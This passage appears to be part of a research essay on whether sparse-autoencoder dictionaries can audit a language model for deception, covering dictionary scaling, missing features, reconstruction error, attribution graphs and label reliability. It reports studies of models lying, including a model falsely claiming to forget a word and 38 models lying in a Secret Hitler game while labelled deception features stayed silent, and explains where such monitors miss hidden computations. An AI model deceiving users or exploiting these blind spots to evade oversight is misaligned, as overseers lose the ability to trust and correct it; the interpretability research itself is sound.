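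According to the rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 83 times the 12 million in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also consider the possibility that a dictionary learns a concept only after it has appeared a fixed number of times in the training text. In that case, the text would also have to grow 83-fold. Compute is proportional to entries multiplied by text, so it would grow by a factor of 83 × 83, or roughly 7,000.

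This estimate assumes that the rule still holds far beyond the sizes the study tested, that training computes every entry for every token, and that 65% of the entries are still dead. If training produced no dead entries, a dictionary with a billion live entries would be only 30 times the size of the one with 34 million and would need about 2,500 times the compute.

The estimate also understates what a complete list would require. A concept at the threshold has only a 50% chance of having an entry, so a nearly complete list would need a larger dictionary. The calculation covers only one layer, and a model may have features that are active less than once in a billion tokens.

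Templeton and colleagues thought their list was quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete. They wrote that finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did, and that the field would need significantly more efficient algorithms.

### Dictionaries for larger models

A few weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, reported progress on dead entries. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 with 40 billion tokens. They found that up to 90% of entries could die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized each entry's encoder weights to align with its direction and added a loss term that trained dead entries to rebuild what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of entries were then dead, which left about 15 million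 live, more than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had, from half as many entries.

Gao and colleagues also found that the text needed to finish training grew more slowly than the dictionary, in proportion to the number of entries raised to the power 0.65. A dictionary 83 times as large would need only about 18 times as much text, so the compute would grow by about 1,500 times instead of 7,000. But they point out that this trend must stop holding at some size. Their autoencoder fires a fixed number of entries on each token, so if the dictionary grows faster than the text, each entry fires on fewer tokens during training. With a dictionary 83 times as large, a typical entry would fire on only about a fifth as many.

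Adding entries also reduces the error slowly. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries, one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and another does not. With 32 entries active on each token, halving the part that shrinks would take about 70 times as many entries.

The required size also depends on the model. Within a series of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed more entries to reach the same error with the same number of entries active, and the error fell more slowly as entries were added. A dictionary large enough for one model may therefore be too small for a larger one. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the work, that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take "billions or trillions of features". Under the assumptions behind the 7,000-fold estimate, a trillion live entries would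 take about 7 billion times the compute.

### Entries that add no new concepts

These estimates assume that new entries describe new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examine a case in which most new entries might not. They call curved features, such as the circle that represents the days of the week, *feature manifolds*.

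Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing a limited number of dictionary entries among features. If every feature is either on or off, the best use of *N* entries is to give one to each of the *N* most common features, which fits the frequency rule. If a feature forms a circle, though, extra entries can keep reducing the loss. When they trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added entries, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens.

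Training may therefore add entries for a common circular feature even while many rare features have none. Suppose that a circular feature is active on one token in 100, and that one more entry for it would reduce the loss by 0.001 each time, or 0.00001 per token on average. An entry for a feature that is active on one token in a million might reduce the loss by 0.9 each time, but that is only 0.0000009 per token on average. Training would add the entry for the circle, although auditors would learn nothing new from it.

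Michaud and colleagues describe this competition with two numbers. They rank the features from most to least common and assume that the frequency of the *i*th feature is proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), so a larger α means that frequency drops off faster down the ranking. They also assume that the loss on a feature with *n* entries is proportional to 1/*n*^β, so a larger β means that a few entries are enough to remove most of it. When β is larger than α, the number of features with entries grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to

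N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, the exponent is about 0.78, so finding ten times as many features would take about 19 times as many entries. Even one manifold can limit how many features a dictionary finds. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave like this. The values 0.34 and 0.05 are two of the estimates Michaud and colleagues discuss, but they call their method for the first highly speculative, and the second comes from artificial features whose strength never varied. When they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two entries per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds will not use up a dictionary. If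 many entries were crowded onto one curve, they would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such entries in published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and in the dictionary they examined closely, each of these had a dead entry as its nearest neighbour.

The Claude 3 Sonnet results are also somewhat reassuring. If most of the new entries had gone to manifolds, the threshold frequency would have fallen more slowly than the number of live entries rose. Instead, it fell almost exactly as fast, at least for names of familiar things and up to 12 million live entries.

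### Concepts missing from the dictionary's text

A dictionary is trained on text its makers choose, and a feature that is never active on that text cannot get an entry, however large the dictionary is. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text similar to the model's early training data. That text included no conversations in the format people use to talk to the finished assistant.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report, shows how much the choice of training data can matter. The researchers studied a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, and a direction that earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusing requests. They trained a dictionary on the model's activations while it read the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. No small set of readable entries added up to the refusal direction. The entry most closely related to refusal was too general,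 and steering with it worked less well than steering with the direction itself. The dictionary might have lacked the relevant concepts or split them across many entries.

The researchers then trained a second dictionary on the same model's activations, this time on chat data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that this dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction better and gave them better features for steering the model. The first dictionary had therefore missed something the model already represented. This is one concept in one small model, but refusal is common in chat models. The researchers also knew in advance which direction to look for. An auditor with only the web-text dictionary might have concluded that the model had no precise feature for refusal.

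A dictionary can sometimes generalise beyond its training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but many entries also fired on pictures of the things they represented. One entry that usually fired on written dialogue and mentions of assistants also fired reliably when people talked to Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers set it to minus two times its normal maximum, the model stopped describing itself as an AI and said it was a person. A dictionary trained without chats could therefore still represent something important about how the model behaves in them. Auditors cannot learn from this result or the refusal result which other features a dictionary has missed.

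### Tests against known features

Researchers can measure gaps more directly when they know what a dictionary ought to contain. Gao and colleagues collected 61 sets of examples for concepts they expected a language model to represent, such as the sentiment of a text or its language. They then looked for the single dictionary entry that best predicted each concept. Larger dictionaries generally did better, and the best entries predicted the concepts better than single numbers from the model's activations. But Gao and colleagues warn that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

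Othello-GPT, a language model trained on records of Othello games, shows how such assumptions can go wrong. Othello is a board game played with black and white discs, and researchers have studied how the model represents the board. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features, a result that Templeton and colleagues cite. Taken at face value, this means the autoencoders missed 95% of the features.

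However, researchers had first assumed that the same model would represent whether a square held a black or a white piece. It turned out to represent whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A dictionary tested against a list based on that assumption could have scored low even if it had found the right features.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by testing whether a dictionary was as useful as one built from prior knowledge. They used GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John. The relevant properties were the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first. To find a direction for "the next name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences where that was true and subtracted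 the average over all sentences. Doing this for every property and name gave them a *supervised dictionary* whose entries had known meanings.

Makelov and colleagues then compared the supervised dictionary with sparse autoencoders. Some autoencoders trained only on sentences of this kind were about as good as the supervised dictionary at changing one property of a sentence inside the model. Dictionaries trained on general web text also contained readable entries for the task, but the researchers claim equal control only for some of the specialised ones. This is encouraging evidence that autoencoders can recover useful features when the training text contains plenty of relevant cases. But the researchers note that working out which properties matter can take considerable effort for each new task.

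Dictionaries did less well on a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether entries in Gemma 2 dictionaries tracked this concept across several collections of questions. Probes trained on the model's activations outperformed the entries, so the activations held information about the concept that no entry captured as well as the probes did.

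### Features spread across layers

A model might also build a feature across several layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so training does little to confine a feature to one layer. Templeton and colleagues call this *cross-layer superposition* and believe that many features in large models are spread out in this way.

They trained on the running total in the middle of the model, so they could collect the parts that earlier layers had contributed but not the parts that later layers would add. If a model computed half of some judgement before the middle layer and half after it, a dictionary at the middle might contain a faint or misleading entry for the judgement, or none. Adding more entries at that layer would not help. Training a dictionary at every layer might pick up the missing parts, but someone would then have to recognise which entries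 in different dictionaries belonged to the same feature.

### Would a dangerous goal be rare?

Ordinary text describes deception so often that a large dictionary will probably have entries for it, and Templeton and colleagues did find some. They also found that an entry could respond both to discussion of an idea and to examples of it. For instance, an entry for security flaws responded to articles about such flaws and to faulty code. The researchers hope that if the training text discusses a danger in the abstract, the dictionary will also detect real cases, though they call the evidence very preliminary.

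The feature that is active when the model deceives someone might also respond to betrayal in novels, in which case ordinary text would be enough to find it. The refusal result is a reason to doubt this. Web text contains many examples of people turning down requests, yet the dictionary trained on it had no precise feature for the chat model's refusals.

Suppose a model has a separate feature for its own deception and deceives its user in one conversation in 10,000. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the feature fires on 20 tokens of each deceptive one, it is active on one chat token in 500,000. Under the frequency rule, a dictionary trained only on such chats would need about 500,000 live entries to have an even chance of including the feature. If chats made up one thousandth of the training text and the feature never fired in the rest, it would be active on one token in 500 million,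 and the dictionary would need about 500 million live entries for the same chance.

Some dangerous features might never fire in the sample. A model might behave differently only when it believes it is unobserved, or has access to certain tools, or is hours into a task. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens and say this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The list could also miss a feature that is too common. If a goal were active at the same strength on every token, training could put its direction into the autoencoder's constant offset. The dictionary would then have no entry for the goal, and an auditor reading only the entries would miss it. Researchers have not shown that any model has such a goal.

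### Ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to train dictionaries on targeted data, and the refusal study shows that this can work. Developers could use conversations, long tasks with tools, and tests designed to elicit misbehavior. In the example above, using only chats reduced the required size a thousandfold.

However, someone has to decide which situations to include. Auditors don't have to name the feature in advance, but they do have to guess which situations activate it. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for a probe, and the method may be good enough for many searches, but it does not support a claim about every situation the model could meet.

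Missing entries may also matter less than the counts suggest, because a model's activations can represent one concept as a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. The 40% of London boroughs without their own entries may well have been present in this form. On this view, a dictionary doesn't need an entry for every concept, just as an English dictionary doesn't need one for every sentence.

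This is a good defence of dictionaries as descriptions, but it weakens the enumerative argument. An auditor reading the labels one at a time would find "large non-capital city" and "New York State" but could not tell that the model also represented New York City. A dangerous aim could likewise be a combination of harmless entries, which is the objection to the fifth premise. With 12 million live entries, there are about 72 trillion pairs and far more groups of three or more.

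Architectures that need less compute could lower these estimates. In 2024, both Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues hoped that future work could use a *mixture of experts*, which divides the entries into groups and uses a small additional network to choose which groups to compute for each token. If the number of groups grew with the dictionary, the compute per token might hardly rise. Going from 12 million to a billion live entries would then take about 83 times the compute, because only the amount of text would have to grow. Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less text by using information about how each activation affects the model's output.

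Even with unlimited compute, researchers would need to know when to stop. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and did not know how to tell whether they had found them all. They also wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. A falling reconstruction error would not show that the list was complete, since Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal no structure.

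## What the dictionary leaves unexplained

Reconstruction error also bears on the third premise of the enumerative argument, that nothing important lies outside the list. It weakens that premise to the extent that the model's later layers rely on the part of the activations that the entries fail to reconstruct.

### Two measures of the same error

Researchers usually report the error as *variance explained*, the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces. If *m* is the average activation, the variance explained is

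1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²).

A dictionary that returned *m* for every input would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The measure weights errors in all directions equally, whether or not later layers use those directions.

In a stricter test, called a *splicing* test, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones and let the later layers continue from there. They then compare the model's loss with and without the replacement. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

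The two measures can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 10 when the text is in English and −10 when it is in French. The second is 1 when a statement in the text is true and −1 when it is false. All four combinations are equally common. Later layers use only the second number to answer "true" or "false", and they give the right answer a probability of 95%. A dictionary has entries for the two languages but none for truth, so it rebuilds the second number as its average, zero.

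The language number contributes 100 to the variance and the truth number contributes 1, so the dictionary, which captures only language, explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. But when researchers replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the later layers get no information about truth and give each option 50%. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69. A dictionary with entries for truth but none for language would explain only 1% of the variance and leave every answer unchanged. If a dictionary had room for only one of the two properties, training would lead it to represent language, because the language number varies more.

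The score can also improve without the dictionary getting better. If the language number were 20 or −20, the same dictionary would explain 99.75% of the variance and the answers would be just as bad. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one person's research log, describes a similar effect in real models. When the number of active entries is fixed, growing activation variance can raise the variance explained with scale, even as the spliced model behaves less like the original. The log recommends judging dictionaries mainly by splicing tests, but does not treat the effect as evidence that interpretability has reached a limit.

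Squared error and damage to predictions often move together. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries and kept the number of active entries fixed, the damage shrank smoothly along with the squared error. But the relationship depended on the kind of autoencoder. On GPT-2 Small, their TopK autoencoders damaged predictions less than other kinds with the same squared error.

### What the large dictionaries lose

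Templeton and colleagues report that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's middle layer, so they may have missed up to 35%. If the missing part consisted of features like those already in the dictionaries, each token could have up to about half as many active features again in addition to those the dictionaries found.

Gao and colleagues tested their dictionary of 16 million entries by splicing it into GPT-4. They first used a common scale on which the original model scores 100% and a model with all its activations at the spliced layer set to zero scores 0%. The spliced model scored 98.2%, but setting a whole layer's activations to zero ruins a model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. If the loss were 2 for the original model and 12 for the ruined one, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. The spliced model would then give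 the correct token about a sixth less probability than the original does on a typical prediction.

Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's version raised GPT-4's loss, on average, to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The last part of training reduces loss only slightly, so this does not mean that the dictionary missed 90% of what GPT-4 knows. But that small reduction includes much of what separates a leading model from a weaker one.

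They also tried a harder test on GPT-2 Small, using only the parts of the dictionary that they could explain. They wrote a simple rule for each entry, based on short patterns of words, to predict how strongly the entry would fire. They then rebuilt the activations from these predictions and put them back into the model. This worked better than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent words, and larger dictionaries did better. The test is a fair measure of how much of a model people have explained because it penalises both missing entries and poor explanations, although the rules could capture only very simple patterns.

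These results also show roughly how much performance developers would lose if they followed the suggestion to run only the part of a model they understand. GPT-4 with the dictionary spliced in would be noticeably worse than the original. The developers would also have to inspect and certify the spliced model, because a finding about it would not automatically apply to the original.

### Whether the remainder is noise

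The missing third of the variance would matter less if it were meaningless. Gao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary could hardly compress. This could explain why part of their error did not shrink with larger dictionaries. Their formula puts that part at about 20% of the variance when 32 entries are active on each token.

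Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either the dictionary's version or a random point equally far from the original. The dictionary's version changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. This seemed to show that dictionaries make especially harmful errors, but the result depends on the comparison. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared in later studies that moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations, instead of in a random direction.

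This is probably because most random directions in a large space have little effect on the later layers, while real activations differ from one another in directions that the model uses. Dictionary errors would then be no worse than other changes of the same size in those directions. This is still evidence against the idea that auditors can ignore the errors as if they were random noise.

Engels and colleagues then examined the errors, using published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded about 247,000 activations and looked for a linear formula that would predict the dictionary's error from the original activation. If a dictionary had no entries for some group of directions, such a formula would predict its error perfectly, as in the example with two numbers, where the error is always the truth number.

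The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the layer and the dictionary, which the researchers summarise as about half. The size of the error alone was easier to predict, and simple formulas accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger dictionaries mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that a linear formula can't predict stayed a roughly constant share of the variance across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. In other layers, its share shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew. If the trend for the middle layers continues, adding entries will never remove this part of the error. Allowing more entries to fire at once did shrink it, but auditors would then have more to interpret on every token.

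To test whether the unpredictable part of the error consists of undiscovered features, the researchers trained one new dictionary on that part and another on the predictable part. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were harder to label accurately. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features.

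The dictionary may also create some of the error itself. In the example with features A, B and C, interference produced an error even though every feature had an entry. Auditors would lose nothing by ignoring this kind of error. Engels and colleagues tried a better method of choosing the strengths while keeping the directions the same. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

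They also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction plus one part of the error at a time. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. So the stubborn part does affect later layers, though nobody knows whether it carries information in a form other than directions or results from the dictionary's mistakes.

### Replacement models and error nodes

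Researchers who trace circuits have to do something with the remainder, and Anthropic's *attribution graphs* show it explicitly. In each layer of a language model, *attention* copies information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then computes something from the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to a block of neurons and is trained to produce the block's output. In the cross-layer version, an entry that reads from layer 5 can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and every later one.

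The result is a *replacement model*, which has entries instead of neurons but keeps the original attention. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million entries, and tested it on tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. It predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The figure would presumably be higher if easy tokens were included, but errors still build up because each layer's errors affect the input to the next.

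For this reason, the researchers use a more exact version when they study a single prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the neurons' output and the entries' output at every layer and token, and add these differences back as constants. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrections guarantee that this *local* replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

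An attribution graph of the local replacement model has a node for each active entry, input token and likely output, and lines that show how much one node contributes to another. The corrections appear as *error nodes*. These have lines going out but none coming in, so a reader can see that they influenced the answer but not what they represent or what caused them.

The graphs can still support useful claims. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph shows two main paths, one from the words "plays" and "sport" that favours sports in general, and one from the player's name that favours basketball. When the researchers suppressed either group of entries in the original model, "basketball" became much less likely, while the other group changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that both paths exist and affect the answer,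 whatever the error nodes contain.

An attribution graph can leave out paths that matter. Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for the 10-million-entry dictionary. The *completeness* score, 0.80, is the share of input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The *replacement* score, 0.61, is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt, so about 39% begins at error nodes. The graphs people read are smaller still, because the researchers by default remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about a further 20%.

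In one case, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the text the transcoder had learned from. But auditors would have the same difficulty if a strange prompt led to harmful behaviour, and people who attack models often use strange prompts.

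The graphs also do not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, because the researchers hold attention fixed. Error nodes do not cover this omission. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it copied the letter "B" from the option containing 1945, but not how it identified that option as correct.

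A replacement model could also have no error on ordinary text and still compute its answers differently from the original. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more in larger dictionaries.

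*what is the functional role of sae errors*, a preliminary report, examined what error nodes do when Gemma-2-2B chooses the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", using sparse autoencoders at each layer. Averaging out the error nodes for the model's running total destroyed the model's performance on the task, but restoring a small group of entries in somewhat later layers fully restored it.

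In the circuit examined, the most important error node fed an entry in the next layer that tracked plural subjects. One suggested explanation is that the error holds a partly formed version of a feature, as cross-layer superposition would predict. That would help auditors who have dictionaries for every layer, but the evidence comes from one grammar task.

The lowest published errors still vary with the size of the model. In 2025, the transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 entries active per token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many entries, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. In the 2026 experiments with partly randomised dictionaries, an ordinary dictionary for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the transcoders rebuild neuron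 outputs at every layer, while the Gemma dictionary rebuilds activations at only one layer.

### From an average error to a verdict

To conclude that a model never deceives its users, auditors also have to account for computations in the remainder, where they have no dictionary entries to read. Nobody has shown that a model contains a dangerous computation there, but a single one would make the conclusion false, and the remainder in current dictionaries is easily large enough to contain one. In the example with two numbers, 1% of the variance determined every answer.

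Raising the variance explained from 65% to 95% would make a hidden computation less likely, but no particular percentage would rule it out. To guarantee a limit on the error's effect, researchers would need to know both ε, the largest error the dictionary makes on any input, and *K*, the largest factor by which later layers can amplify an error into a change in the output. The error could change the output by at most *K* × ε. Neither variance explained nor the average loss in a splicing test provides these numbers.

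An average can hide total failure on rare inputs. Suppose a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on average. If it rebuilt nothing on one token in 10,000, that would account for only about 0.01 of the 10 percentage points. In the splicing test, a loss increase of 10 on each of those tokens would raise the average loss by only 0.001, too little to notice beside the typical increase from splicing. A model that deceives its users in one conversation in 10,000 could do so entirely on tokens like these.

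The grammar study contains a real example of a misleading average. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes seemed to reproduce 83% of the model's performance. Prompts on which the model's own predictions were uncertain had distorted this score, and excluding them lowered it to 53%. Even 53% was not typical of individual prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

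Much of what the dictionary leaves unexplained may be *dense*, meaning it is active on nearly every token. Sparse autoencoders represent dense signals poorly because they limit how many entries can be active at once, and an entry that always fires uses up part of that limit. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small component without a sparsity penalty to absorb the dense part. This might well reduce the error, but auditors would then have to interpret the new component, because a dense signal could be something mundane, such as the position in the text, or a goal that is always active.

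Another reply is that auditors can monitor the remainder even if they can't read it. Gao and colleagues mention anomaly detection as a use for dictionaries that deserves study. Because the error's size is so predictable, auditors could calculate the expected size for each token and flag any token where the real error was much larger. This would probably flag the scrambled request for malware, and someone could then examine that conversation by other means.

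Such an alarm would be better at catching unfamiliar inputs than hidden computations. In the example with two numbers, the error is 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. Its size never changes, so the alarm would stay silent even though the missing number decides every answer. Auditors would have to track the direction of the error and find out what it meant, which the dictionary was supposed to do. Unusual spelling and rare languages would also cause false alarms.

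Researchers can also reduce the damage by changing what the dictionary learns. Gao and colleagues cite a proposal by Braun and others to train it *end to end*, which rewards it for preserving the model's final predictions instead of the activations. In the example, this dictionary would learn the truth number first, because the language number has no effect on the answers. This is a sensible response to the weakness of squared error, and it makes the entries more relevant to what the model does.

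Training a dictionary minimises an average over a sample of text, so a rare computation would have little influence on that average. The dictionary may also learn to produce the right predictions by a route that the model does not use. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder to match every layer's neurons, not only the final output, partly to make this less likely. Training the model itself to be sparse would avoid the mismatch between model and dictionary, but developers would have to build a new model instead of auditing the one they have.

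## Whether a deception label reveals deception

Even if a dictionary contained every feature and rebuilt the activations perfectly, auditors would still have to trust its labels (the fourth premise of the enumerative argument) and work out from them how the model behaves (the fifth). Templeton and colleagues faced both problems when they found features for deception, secrecy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned readers not to infer much from these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

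Any model trained on the web will learn to represent lying, and most capable models can write a lie, for instance when a novelist asks for a con artist's dialogue. A judgment about alignment concerns only whether the model deceives the people it interacts with. Templeton and colleagues therefore thought that the mere existence of a deception feature should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is, and they were more interested in when such features fire.

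### The safety-relevant entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers named one entry "treacherous turns", a phrase from AI safety for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. The texts that activate the entry most strongly describe more ordinary betrayals, such as a website that adds advertising once it dominates its market, or a prosecutor who breaks a promise after the suspect has confessed. An entry for biding one's time fires on characters waiting for revenge, and an entry for secrecy fires on covert operations and secret court orders.

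Steering some of these entries changed what the model did. When the researchers fixed the secrecy entry at five times its highest recorded value and gave the model space to think out loud, it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Fixing an entry for scam emails at ten times its maximum made the model write a fraudulent request for money, which it would normally refuse to do.

These experiments show that the model is capable of deception, but not that it deceives anyone in normal use. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about an entry for hatred and slurs. When they set that entry to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They say this does not mean the model would say racist things in normal use, because they may have forced it to do something it had been trained to resist.

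In another experiment, the model gave a false answer without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word, which it cannot do because the word remains in the text it is processing, and it answered that it had. They found an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer. When they set this entry to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and answered that it could not forget things. Turning up an entry for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

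This result supports using dictionaries, because the researchers might not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict. But an auditor searching labels for signs of deception would have had little reason to pick out this entry, because its label did not mention lying and turning it up made the model more truthful. The researchers knew where to look because they already knew the answer was false.

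Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and ignored features that also fired on a question about the weather. Those that remained included features for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, for ghosts, for being trapped, and for people who say insincerely that they are fine. They warn that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals. The model might use the feature when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

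A feature correctly labeled "deception" can still give mostly false alarms when it is used to detect deception by the model. Suppose that, in a million conversations, a model deceives its user in 100 and discusses deception innocently in 20,000 others. If the feature fires in all of these and nowhere else, its label is accurate every time, but the model deceives its user in fewer than one in 200 of the conversations where the feature fires.

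### How a label can mislead

Researchers usually label an entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly, but weaker activations may mean something else. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge entry responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and an entry for transport infrastructure responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues suggest this could happen because activation strength represents the model's confidence, the entry covers related ideas, the dictionary is imperfect, or the label is slightly wrong.

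The researchers were not very worried by this, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. But the most active entries on a prompt are not always the ones that determine the answer. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers removed the active entries to measure their effects on this answer, and only three of the ten most active entries were among the ten with the largest effects. The entry for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. The entry for California was the 97th most active, so an auditor who read the labels of the ten most active entries would have missed both.

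An entry's effects can also differ from what its triggers suggest. One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, this entry contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal. Its label accurately describes the harmful content it fires on, so an auditor might well treat it as a sign of danger, but in this conversation it helped prevent harm.

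### How researchers score labels

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual way of scoring labels in a 2025 research update. It resembles the method of Cunningham and colleagues, but the score is a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the predictions put the texts in the right order. The model that writes the label is also given texts on which the entry fires weakly or not at all.

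Researchers have often reported the average label score over all entries, which can be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 entries that each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9, and 100 entries that each fire on one token in ten and score 0.1. The average score is about 0.89. But an average token activates ten of the low-scoring entries and only about 0.1 of the high-scoring ones, so almost everything that fires has a poor label. Weighting each entry by how often it fires lowers the average to about 0.11.

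Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted score alongside the ordinary one. The weighted score better measures how much of a typical text people can interpret, but it is even less useful for finding rare dangers. If an entry fires once in ten million tokens, its label could be completely wrong without noticeably changing the weighted average.

Neither score measures what an entry does inside the model, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly randomised dictionaries scored almost as well on labels as an ordinary one. A high score is therefore good evidence that a label predicts when an entry fires on text like the test sample. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses the entry as the label suggests, or that the label will hold in situations missing from the sample.

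### Labels tested on lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels on models that were lying to win a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a board game in which some players have to hide which side they are on. Each model read an invented record of earlier rounds that cast it as the secret leader of the fascist side. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance. The rules forbade lying but included no way to enforce the ban, so the model could tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win.

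All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the results do not show how often a given model would lie. The researchers also tried versions without political terms. In one about snails and slugs, all six models they tested lied at least once.

In published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, entries labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most of the lies. Of the entries expected to fire, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

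Steering did not stop the lies either. The researchers used a commercial tool to adjust more than 100 entries related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, even with these entries at their lowest setting. Raising them did not help. Turning down an entry for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool could control at least some topics.

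The labels may be wrong, or they may correctly describe text about deception while the model's own lies depend on something else. The model may also have been mainly representing a game and its rules, since lying about one's side is part of Secret Hitler. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, but the findings are direct evidence against an audit that treats inactive deception features as a sign of honesty.

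The dictionaries looked more useful without labels. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that gave a model the chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade but did not make it, or refused. The entries' average activations differed between trades and refusals, and the two groups formed visible clusters in a plot.

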